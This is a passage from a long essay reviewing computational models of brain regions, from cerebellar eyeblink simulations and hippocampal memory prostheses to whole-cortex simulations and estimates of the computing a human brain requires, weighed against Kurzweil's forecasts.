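3. After many trials, the Purkinje cells receive less excitation at this point in the tone, so they fire more slowly.
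4. The deeper neurons are then free to fire, and they send the command to blink shortly before the puff is due.

As a simplified example, suppose a hundred granule cells are active at each moment, each with a synapse of strength 1, and every puff weakens the synapses active just before it by 1%. After a hundred trials, the total excitation just before the puff has fallen from 100 to about 37. Earlier in the tone, when different granule cells are active, it is still 100, so the Purkinje cell has learned to slow down at the right time. If the experimenter keeps playing the tone without the puff, the climbing fibre fires less than usual, the synapses recover, and the blink disappears.

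After Mauk and his colleagues tuned its parameters, the simulation matched experiments on people and animals reasonably well. Removing parts of it also had effects like those of damaging a rabbit's cerebellum. The damage results are probably better evidence than the match, because a modeller can often tune parameters until a simulation fits one set of data.

Later work showed that the simulation lacked a connection. Purkinje cells inhibit some of the cells that inhibit them. *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons* (2022) describes adding this connection to an established simulation of the same circuit. The activity of these inhibitory cells had been unrelated to the learned blinks, but with the connection added, some of them tracked the blinks, as some do in live animals. The earlier simulation had learned to blink without the connection, so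 its success did not show that its wiring was complete.

Kurzweil said in 2007 that the simulation could easily be scaled up, and he was broadly right. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) described a different cerebellar model, with more than a million neurons, that ran as fast as a real cerebellum. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) described a human-scale model with 68 billion neurons. This model produced plausible patterns of activity when tested on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. But a person's cerebellum also helps with walking, speaking and catching a ball, and to learn these skills the model would need signals that adding neurons doesn't supply.

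Researchers are still revising the theory of how the cerebellum learns. Geminiani, Casellato and colleagues (2024), in *Mesoscale simulations predict the role of synergistic cerebellar plasticity*, simulated eyelid conditioning with changes at several kinds of synapse. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) treats the air puff as a punishment for having the eye open, and the circuit as learning to avoid it. Both models can learn to blink, so that result doesn't show which is right.

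In 2014 Ivan Herreros and colleagues went further and connected a model of the cerebellum to a living rat. They had anaesthetised the rat, which prevented its own cerebellum from learning to blink at a tone. The model received signals from the pathways that normally lead into the cerebellum and sent its output to those that lead out of it. With the model connected, the rat learned the response and later unlearned it. The model had performed one function of the cerebellum, although changes in the recorded signals over time limited its performance.

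### Berger's model of the hippocampus

The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events. A patient known as H.M. lost this ability after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and some of the surrounding tissue in 1953. Signals pass through several areas of the hippocampus, and one step takes them from area CA3 to area CA1. Ted Berger and his colleagues at the University of Southern California set out to replace this step with a chip. They began by stimulating slices of rat hippocampus millions of times and recording the output each input produced.

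They developed what they call a multi-input, multi-output model, which predicts the spikes of CA1 neurons from those of CA3 neurons. For each CA1 neuron, it calculates

*w*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

and predicts a spike whenever *w* reaches a threshold. Here *u* is the combined effect of recent spikes from CA3, *a* is the after-effect of the neuron's own last spikes, and *ε* is random noise. The modellers estimate these effects from recordings, without measuring any synapses or channels.

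The combined effect of two input spikes can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If each adds 0.4 and the threshold is 1, two spikes add up to 0.8 and the neuron doesn't fire. But if recordings show that a pair ten milliseconds apart adds a further 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the neuron fires. The model is functional, much like the integrate-and-fire neurons with moving thresholds that predicted spikes well.

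*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes the statistical test that Berger's group uses to check the model's predictions against real spikes. The test calculates how many spikes the model predicted for each interval between real spikes. For example, a prediction of ten spikes a second over a 50-millisecond interval gives half a spike. If the model is accurate, these numbers average one and follow a known distribution. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that the model passed such tests on recordings from eight people with epilepsy.

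Kurzweil reported in 2005 that the group planned to disable part of an animal's hippocampus and see whether the chip could restore its memory. *Memory Prosthesis*, another review, describes how they did this in rats, using a task in which a rat must remember its first choice and then make the opposite one. The researchers used chemicals to disrupt the connection between CA3 and CA1. The chip recorded spikes in CA3, predicted what CA1 should do, and stimulated CA1 accordingly. Rats succeeded more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than 50% without it. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that in a related experiment, the stimulation reached CA1 within 50 milliseconds of the signals in CA3.

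This is the best evidence that Berger's model can stand in for part of the hippocampus. However, the rats only had to remember one of two options, so the chip only had to produce patterns that distinguished between them. Restoring memories of an ordinary day would be much harder. The modellers also need recordings from a working hippocampus, which someone who can no longer form memories may not be able to provide.

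### Trials in patients

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) described the first trial of the system in people. The eight patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. They looked at a picture on a screen, then had to pick it out from several others after a short delay. The researchers fitted the model to each patient's recordings and stimulated CA1 with the patterns it predicted while the patient looked at new pictures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports an improvement of 35 to 37% over baseline, so a patient who had scored 60% would score about 82%.

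The patients' own hippocampi were still working, so the trial tested whether the model could improve the region's performance, not whether it could replace the region. It is still impressive that stimulation based on the model helped, because random stimulation either didn't change patients' scores or lowered them.

In a larger study, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool. They used the original model in some patients and a newer memory decoding model in others. The newer model looks for patterns of spikes that accompany a category of picture, such as animals or tools. It then supplies a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category. The patients later had to recognise pictures they had seen during the task. Their average scores were:

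| Patients' history | Number | No stimulation | Stimulation from the model | Random or wrong-category stimulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder head injuries | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

Stimulation from the models improved average scores by about ten percentage points in every group, so the averages don't support Roeder and colleagues' conclusion that it helped patients with head injuries more. The researchers also left pictures of buildings out of the results for the newer model because stimulation had made patients worse at remembering them. This omission makes the model look more reliable than it was.

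*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2018 paper, describes what appears to be the most recent published trial. The researchers tested the fixed patterns in 14 patients and compared recognition with and without stimulation for each patient and each category of picture, making 67 comparisons in all. Stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved recognition in nine comparisons and worsened it in five. Stimulation with a pattern for the wrong category improved it in seven and worsened it in nine. With all categories combined, matching stimulation improved recognition in three patients and worsened it in four.

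All nine improvements from matching patterns came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This may be a real effect, but each comparison involved only six or seven stimulated pictures on average. Roeder and colleagues estimate that their tests had about a 10% chance of detecting a true effect. With a conventional 5% threshold, about three of the 67 comparisons would appear significant by chance. In those six patients, patterns for the wrong category improved memory as often as they impaired it, so the patterns may have affected memory without carrying the specific content the researchers intended.

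Song, who helped develop the system, thinks it has shown that artificial patterns can influence memory (*Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, 2026). But he notes that researchers have recorded and stimulated only small numbers of neurons, in restricted tasks. He regards it as an open question whether anyone can write a genuine experience into the hippocampus. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, calls current approaches to replacing memory circuits "still largely exploratory".

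### Matching a region, replacing it and learning from it

People can reasonably disagree about whether these regions count as modelled, because a model can succeed in several ways. One way is to reproduce a region's responses to stimuli the experimenter chose, as the models of hearing and blinking did. Such a model captures something about the region, but it may respond wrongly to stimuli nobody tried.

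Researchers can also test a model by using it to replace a region of a living brain, but the rest of the brain can compensate for a poor replacement. A cochlear implant uses around twenty electrodes in place of about 3,500 sensory cells, yet many deaf people who receive one learn to follow speech. Kurzweil notes that the nervous system reorganises to interpret the implant's signals. An implant can therefore work well without an accurate model of the cochlea. For the same reason, a chip that successfully replaced the hippocampus would not prove that its designers understood memory.

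Finally, a model can provide a method that engineers use elsewhere, and its accuracy about the brain then matters even less. In 1975 Albus turned his theory of the cerebellum into a controller for robot arms. It divides the arm's possible positions into overlapping groups and stores a correction for each group, so what it learns in one position carries over to nearby ones. The controller would be just as useful if Albus had been wrong about the cerebellum. Kurzweil needs models that provide such methods, but he also treats their agreement with experiments as evidence that scientists are coming to understand the brain, though a model can agree with experiments without providing a useful method, or the reverse.

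### Kurzweil's forecast for the other regions

In a September 2005 interview about his book, excerpted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil said that scientists already had models and simulations of "a couple dozen regions" of the brain. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In a Computerworld interview about the same book, he predicted a very accurate, detailed simulation of every region by the late 2020s, which he also called conservative.

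The two dozen modeled regions were a small and unrepresentative share of the several hundred Kurzweil counted. If Watts's model covered 15 of them, as Kurzweil said in 2006, more than half belonged to the early stages of hearing. In his chapter, he mentions 38 visual areas and says scientists had preliminary models of two. He also describes the cerebral cortex, which does most of the planning and conscious thinking, as the least understood part of the brain. The regions with working models were mostly those where experimenters could control the input and knew roughly what the output should be, so it was risky to assume that models of the other regions would follow at the same pace.

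The mid-2020s have passed without effective models of the whole brain. Even for the regions Kurzweil used as examples, researchers in 2026 have a human-scale model of the cerebellum, tested on one reflex, and a memory chip with mixed results in patients. His later deadline hasn't quite arrived, but this work gives no reason to expect that models of the remaining regions will be finished by then.

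Research on vision has made more progress, though not in the way he expected. In 2007 he reported that Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision at MIT, had used discoveries about the visual cortex to improve his computer vision system. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed that artificial networks could also help explain the brain. Their network, trained to recognise objects, predicted about half of the explainable variation in neurons' responses in a high-level visual area of monkeys. It did better than earlier models based on the visual system, although they had not fitted the network itself to recordings from that area.

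## Simulating the mammalian cortex, and the computing a brain needs

Most of the brain regions that Kurzweil could cite as modelled in 2005 lay outside the cerebral cortex. That year the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, to rebuild the cortex cell by cell on a supercomputer. Other groups have since designed networks to perform particular tasks or trained networks to predict recordings from real neurons. Several have simulated as many neurons as the largest computers can hold.

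### Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex

*Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, from an area that handles touch. The model contained about 31,000 neurons of 55 types, and each neuron was represented by a compartmental model with ion channels.

Nobody had measured how these neurons were connected. With 55 types there are 3,025 possible pathways from one type to another, and experimenters had recorded from connected pairs of cells in only a small fraction of them. Markram's group filled in the rest with an algorithm:

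1. They placed digital copies of real neurons in the volume, at the density estimated for each type and layer.
2. A program found the points where one neuron's axon passed close to another's dendrite.
3. Passing close isn't enough to make a synapse, so the program discarded contacts until two quantities agreed with laboratory data. One was the number of synapses per connected pair, and the other was the density of the swellings on axons where synapses form.

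This left about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses, or between four and five synapses per connection. Fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of neurons were connected. The procedure produces a typical piece of cortex rather than a copy of any particular rat's cortex. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* analysed seven versions of the wiring generated from the same rules.

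The model reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and live animals, although nobody had adjusted its parameters to fit them. For example, some of its neurons fired in step with their neighbours while others fired independently, as they do in live animals. This is good evidence that many features of cortical activity follow from the types of cell and the statistics of the wiring. The simulation provides much less evidence about what the activity achieves, because a rat uses this tissue to feel its surroundings, but the model had no body and had learned nothing.

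Blue Brain's later model is about 140 times larger. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, describe its 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, which cover eight neighbouring subregions. They followed a strict rule against tuning. For instance, once they had fitted a synapse to recordings from pairs of cells, they never changed its strength to make the whole network behave better. They left only ten parameters free, which set the strength and noisiness of the input standing in for the rest of the brain.

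With those ten settings fixed, the model reproduced the firing rates of the cortex's layers and, to within milliseconds, the timing of their responses to a simple touch. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* reports that a 210,000-neuron part of the model closely matched recorded responses to a whisker flick. Isbister and colleagues also recreated five published experiments but used two of them to calibrate the model, so at most three were independent tests. Some of the data came from mice, adult rats or neighbouring parts of the cortex, because nobody had the right measurements for young rats.

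### What the Human Brain Project promised and delivered

In a 2009 talk, Markram said that his group could build a human brain in ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Simulating the whole human brain was the project's best-known goal.

Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In July 2014 more than 150 of them signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and about 800 people eventually signed. A mediation committee accepted much of the criticism in 2015. Markram lost control of the project, which turned towards building tools for other researchers.

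The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and two machines whose electronics imitate networks of spiking neurons, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

One of its more practical results came from models far coarser than Blue Brain's. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille represent each region of an epileptic patient's brain with a few equations, fit them to that patient's scans and recordings, and estimate where the seizures start. Surgeons have tried this method in a French clinical trial. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics (2026)*, a review, helps explain why a coarse model was the better choice. Simulations that compute every spike need a lot of computing power, and their parameters are hard to infer from a recording, so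 they are poorly suited to fitting one patient after another. The review doesn't treat spiking models as a failure, but it argues that medicine will need simpler descriptions however powerful those models become.

### Spaun, a model designed to perform tasks

Blue Brain's critics often pointed out that its simulated cortex didn't do anything. In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons that performs eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, recalling lists, counting and completing patterns. Its input is images of digits and symbols, each 28 by 28 pixels, and it answers by writing with a simulated arm. Shown 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55, it can write 555.

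Eliasmith's group got neurons to do these things by calculating the synaptic weights. Suppose two neurons together represent a number *x* between −1 and 1. The first fires at 50 + 50*x* spikes a second and the second at 50 − 50*x*. Multiplying the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01, then adding the results, gives *x*. To send 2*x* to the next group of neurons, the designer doubles both multipliers. With many neurons that respond in different ways, suitable multipliers can also approximate *x*² and other curves. The designer chooses what each group of neurons should compute, and a standard calculation supplies the weights between the groups.

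The groups correspond roughly to regions of the brain, and the whole network stays the same from task to task. Spaun also makes some human-like mistakes. For example, it recalls the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, although nobody programmed that pattern in directly.

Spaun shows that a single network of spiking neurons can perform quite varied mental tasks. It is weaker evidence about how the brain does them, because its design came largely from Eliasmith's theory rather than from measured wiring. It is also less of a step towards general intelligence than its eight tasks might suggest, because its designers built in the abilities it needed for all of them and it couldn't have learned a new one on its own.

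### From a patch of mouse cortex to all of it

The Allen Institute in Seattle has built its models mainly from its own surveys of mouse cells and their connections. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues there published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. They built two versions with the same wiring. In one, about 50,000 cells at the centre had branching dendrites and ion channels, and simpler neurons surrounded them. In the other, every neuron was a single integrate-and-fire point.

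The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates in response to moving visual patterns, so the extra detail in the cells made little difference to that result. To match the recordings, however, Billeh's group had to adjust the strengths of the connections between different classes of cell.

In 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated the whole mouse cortex rather than a single area. Their model has almost ten million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. Simulating one second of activity took up to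 32 seconds.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thought Fugaku could hold a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The synapses in the simulated mouse cortex don't change with experience. The model also lacks neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond, and receives only crude sensory input. The run was an engineering success, and the team didn't claim that the model could see or learn as a mouse does.

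### The MICrONS map and a network that predicts neurons

All the cortical models above relied on inferred or designed wiring. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) aimed to measure the actual wiring. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, funded it in the hope that the cortex's methods would improve machine learning. The project is therefore one of the most direct attempts at the kind of reverse engineering Kurzweil proposed.

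Researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched videos. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used software to trace the cells from slice to slice. The main results appeared in April 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and covers roughly 0.2% of the mouse's brain. People have checked and corrected only a small fraction of the neurons.

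The map can be used to test Blue Brain's assumption that wiring follows mostly from which cells happen to pass close together. Closeness explains only part of the wiring. Neurons that respond to similar things in a video connect to each other more often than other neurons whose branches run equally near each other. Several kinds of inhibitory cell also connect preferentially to particular targets, or to particular parts of their targets.

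Isbister and colleagues applied the second finding to their own model, rewiring it so that inhibitory cells followed the targeting rules seen in the MICrONS data. Inhibitory cells then received more inhibition than in the original and needed stronger input from outside the model to reach their normal firing rates. The strength of that input was one of the few things the modellers were free to set, so they can't tell which wiring is right by matching the firing rates alone.

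The project also produced a different kind of model, an artificial neural network that Eric Wang and colleagues trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. The network predicts how active each recorded neuron will be from a video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. Most of the network is common to all the mice. To apply it to a new mouse, the researchers keep this shared part fixed and use a fairly short recording to fit the small part specific to that mouse's neurons.

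They trained the network on natural videos, then tested it on new kinds of stimulus, such as fields of moving dots and noise patterns. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, after allowing for variation in the neurons' responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus. The network predicted responses to the new stimuli well, including which directions of movement individual neurons preferred, which a model that had merely memorised typical responses to typical scenes would not have done. It also clearly outperformed earlier models on natural video.

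The network contains nothing from the wiring map, however. It is a functional model of the visual cortex, as Berger's is of the hippocampus. Researchers can run thousands of trial images through it in an afternoon, which they could never do with a live mouse, but they can't learn from it which circuits produce the responses. The network also outputs only activity levels and doesn't model how a mouse uses what it sees, for example to run from a hawk.

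### As many neurons as a human brain

In October 2005, a month after Kurzweil's book came out, the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network of 100 billion neurons and nearly a quadrillion synapses, numbers comparable to those in the human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. He couldn't store so many synapses, so his program regenerated the same random connections at every time step.

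Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman later built a smaller model of the whole cortex with more realistic anatomy. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* notes that the model produced several of the rhythms found in human brains, but lists its extreme sensitivity to starting conditions as a shortcoming. But real brains may be just as sensitive.

Competition to build larger simulations has also caused bad feeling. In 2009 an IBM group announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as it attributed to a cat's cortex. Markram publicly called the claim a hoax because the simulated neurons were so simple. In 2014 other neuroscientists objected to Markram's project.

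Supercomputers have since made human-sized simulations much faster. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that houses Fugaku, reports simulating 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. It calls this the first simulation at human scale, presumably because the model included the anatomy of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, writes that the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers inferred the wiring from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

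*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of 2026, which simulated 86 billion neurons and the brain's full complement of 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each block and the strength of the connections between blocks. Within these limits, they assigned the connections between individual neurons, and the strengths of those connections, at random. All the neurons were integrate-and-fire neurons. The synapses were fixed because Feng and colleagues thought too little was known to model learning across the whole brain.

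Storing 100 trillion synapses was a problem for them too, and they solved it much as Izhikevich had. Each time a neuron fires, the program regenerates its random connections from a fixed seed. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because the connections are random and never change. Simulating a brain that had learned a language would require storing the connections that learning had changed.

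Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks as evidence that the model behaves like a brain. They show these in a normal setting and in one meant to represent epilepsy, where the activity is more irregular and clustered. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals from real brains. They report how much arithmetic the machine performed but not how fast the simulation ran compared with a living brain.

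| Model | Neurons | Where the wiring came from | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | Overlap of axons and dendrites | Reproduced slice and animal experiments |
| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million | Calculated by its designers | Performed eight tasks |
| Blue Brain, 2026 | 4.2 million | Overlap, plus data on longer connections | Matched responses to touch, layer by layer |
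| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | Allen Institute surveys | Ran 32 times slower than real time |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | One person's MRI | Fitted to that person's brain scans |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | MRI, with random details | Different activity in normal and epileptic settings |

The largest models have passed some of the weakest tests. If Feng and colleagues changed the random seed in their model, they would get a different set of 100 trillion synapses but presumably much the same activity. Nobody would expect a person to survive having all their synapses randomly redrawn. A model's neuron count shows how much the computer can hold, but its fidelity depends on whether its connections and cells resemble those of a working brain. Zanichelli and colleagues scored many brain models on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all of them.

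None of these models shows general intelligence either, so their size gives little direct support to the existence-proof argument. But their lack of general intelligence isn't evidence against the argument, which concerns a model that preserves what matters in a brain, and no one claims that these do.

### Scaling up from the retina

Hardware is easier to assess than fidelity, because people can estimate how much computing a faithful or functional model would need and compare that with existing machines. Modern estimates use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Kurzweil's "calculations" and Moravec's "instructions" are looser units, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

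Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement before sending its results to the brain, and as a roboticist he knew what it cost a computer to do the same. In a 1998 article he reasoned as follows. The retina reports on about a million points of the image, roughly ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes

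10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's processing tissue about 0.02 grams, so the brain is about 75,000 times heavier. Multiplying the estimate of the retina's computing by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10¹³, which Moravec rounded up to 10¹⁴.

The method has the advantage of starting from something engineers have already done. But the estimate depends on the choice to scale by weight. Scaling by neuron count gives roughly 10¹² instead, because the brain has only about 860 times as many neurons as the retina, which has around 100 million. The retina may also do more than Moravec thought. Physiologists have since found more than thirty types of output cell in the mouse retina, each signalling something different about the image. And the edge-detecting cells of the eye might be a poor guide to how much computation memory or planning requires.

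Kurzweil used Moravec's figure and two others based on models from his own chapter. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ operations per second. Kurzweil put the regions responsible at 0.1% or more of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by a thousand to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The Texas simulation of the cerebellum needed about 10⁴ operations per second for each neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

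The three estimates are quite close, but they all depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size as these few parts.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Other estimates start from the brain's components. For a model detailed enough for uploading, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second by 10³ calculations per event to get 10¹⁹ calculations per second (Rathi, 2022, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*). With 10¹⁴ synapses, this implies that each synapse passes on about a hundred spikes a second. Most neurons in the cortex fire far less often, perhaps once a second on average, because the brain does not have the energy for more. At that rate, with the same number of calculations per event, the estimate falls to 10¹⁷.

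Joe Carlsmith reviewed the whole subject for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. His estimate from the brain's mechanisms can be reproduced roughly as follows:

| Quantity | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith also used the brain's energy use to estimate an upper limit on its computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. So the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If an operation on a computer corresponds to erasing at least a few bits, the brain does the equivalent of no more than roughly 10²¹ operations a second. Real cells probably operate far below this limit.

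Combining these and other methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10²¹. Both figures depend on having the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

### Which details have to be in the model

In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which treated copying a brain as an engineering problem. The work would involve scanning a preserved brain in fine detail, turning the images into a model and running the model on a computer. They didn't claim to know how detailed it must be. Instead, they assumed that there is some level below which further detail stops mattering, and estimated the computing needed for each candidate:

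| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Ion channels and voltage in each compartment | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cell | 10²⁵ |
| Individual molecules moving at random | 10⁴³ |

Most participants at a workshop they organised expected the right level of detail to be somewhere from the second row to the fourth. The highest estimate in that range is still ten million times the lowest. The number of synapses and their average rate of use are each uncertain by a factor of only about ten, so the level of detail affects the estimate more than anything else.

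The Fugaku run allows a rough check on the third row. Feng and colleagues report that it performed an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 32 seconds of computing for each second of activity, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per neuron per simulated second. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives around 2 × 10²¹. Most of the human brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that would need less computing, while large human pyramidal cells might need more. The result is within a factor of ten of the figure Sandberg and Bostrom gave seventeen years earlier.

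The computing required also depends on how efficiently people model each neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues needed 9.2 million parameters to imitate one pyramidal cell. If a computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond, imitating 86 billion such cells takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations per second. Four years later, Spieler's unit imitated the same cell with fewer than ten thousand parameters, which lowers the figure to less than 2 × 10¹⁸. Such estimates depend on the best model found so far, so they are more likely to fall than to rise as modelling improves, unless researchers discover that the model left out something essential.

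### The largest machines of 2026

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine led the June 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test. The American machine El Capitan came second with 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The test uses high-precision arithmetic, which a brain model might not need. El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on a different test that allows lower precision. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) cautioned that the list doesn't show which computer is fastest for AI work.

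| Estimate | Operations per second | Machines like LineShine needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 1/22,000 |
| Kurzweil, functional model | 10¹⁶ | 1/220 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range from mechanisms | 10¹⁷ | 1/22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | about 1/2 |
| Kurzweil, upload | 10¹⁹ | 5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, ion channels | 10²² | 4,500 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10²⁵ | 4.5 million |

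These comparisons overstate how well the machines can simulate a brain, because arithmetic is rarely the bottleneck. CerebroSim used most of LineShine but sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the machine's speed on the standard test. The processors spend much of their time fetching scattered synapse data from memory. Spikes also travel between processors as small messages averaging 357 bytes, and sending these separately would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity. LineShine is similarly slow, at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, on a test that TOP500 uses to represent data-heavy scientific work.

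In an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern GPU can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what that GPU holds. Schons estimates that, with each neuron as simple as possible, a mouse brain would take about 20 GPUs to run and a human brain 20,000. Some companies already own more GPUs than that, but matching the brain's low power use would be harder. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, about two million times as much as a brain.

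The history of these machines also shows that raw speed is not enough to tell whether a computer can simulate a brain. In 2011, Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶, the speed he considered enough for a whole human mind. *Digital Twin Brain (2023)* describes a run that used almost the whole machine to simulate 1.86 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain, and took 41 minutes for each second of activity. The K computer was simulating neurons one by one, while Kurzweil's figure assumed efficient functional models of every brain region, which nobody has yet built.

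The premise that people can build computers able to run a suitable model therefore looks secure if functional models or simple spiking neurons are enough. If the model must include every ion channel, the Fugaku figures imply that the largest machines are about a thousand times too slow, and memory requirements widen the gap. That gap might close within a few decades if hardware keeps improving. A model that tracks the chemistry inside each cell would remain infeasible for much longer. According to the Allen Institute's May 2026 account of the field, researchers expect that emulating a human brain would take an entire data centre and is probably still a few decades away, partly because they lack the measurements needed to build the model.

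## Whole nervous systems: the worm and the fruit fly

Every simulation of a human-sized brain has used mostly invented connections, because nobody has mapped the real ones. Researchers have mapped the neurons and the synapses between them in two much smaller animals. Such a map, called a connectome, lets them test how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring.

Well before anyone had finished a fly's connectome, neuroscientists disagreed about how much connectomes could explain. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung argued in a 2012 public debate that connectomes could reveal how brains perceive and remember. His opponent, J. Anthony Movshon, replied that someone could know every connection in a brain and still not understand how it turns electrical signals into behaviour.

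### The worm's 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the usual adult form has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of them, traced by hand through thousands of electron microscope photographs. Any laptop can simulate 302 simple neurons, but forty years later nobody has produced a simulation that specialists accept as a faithful copy of the worm.

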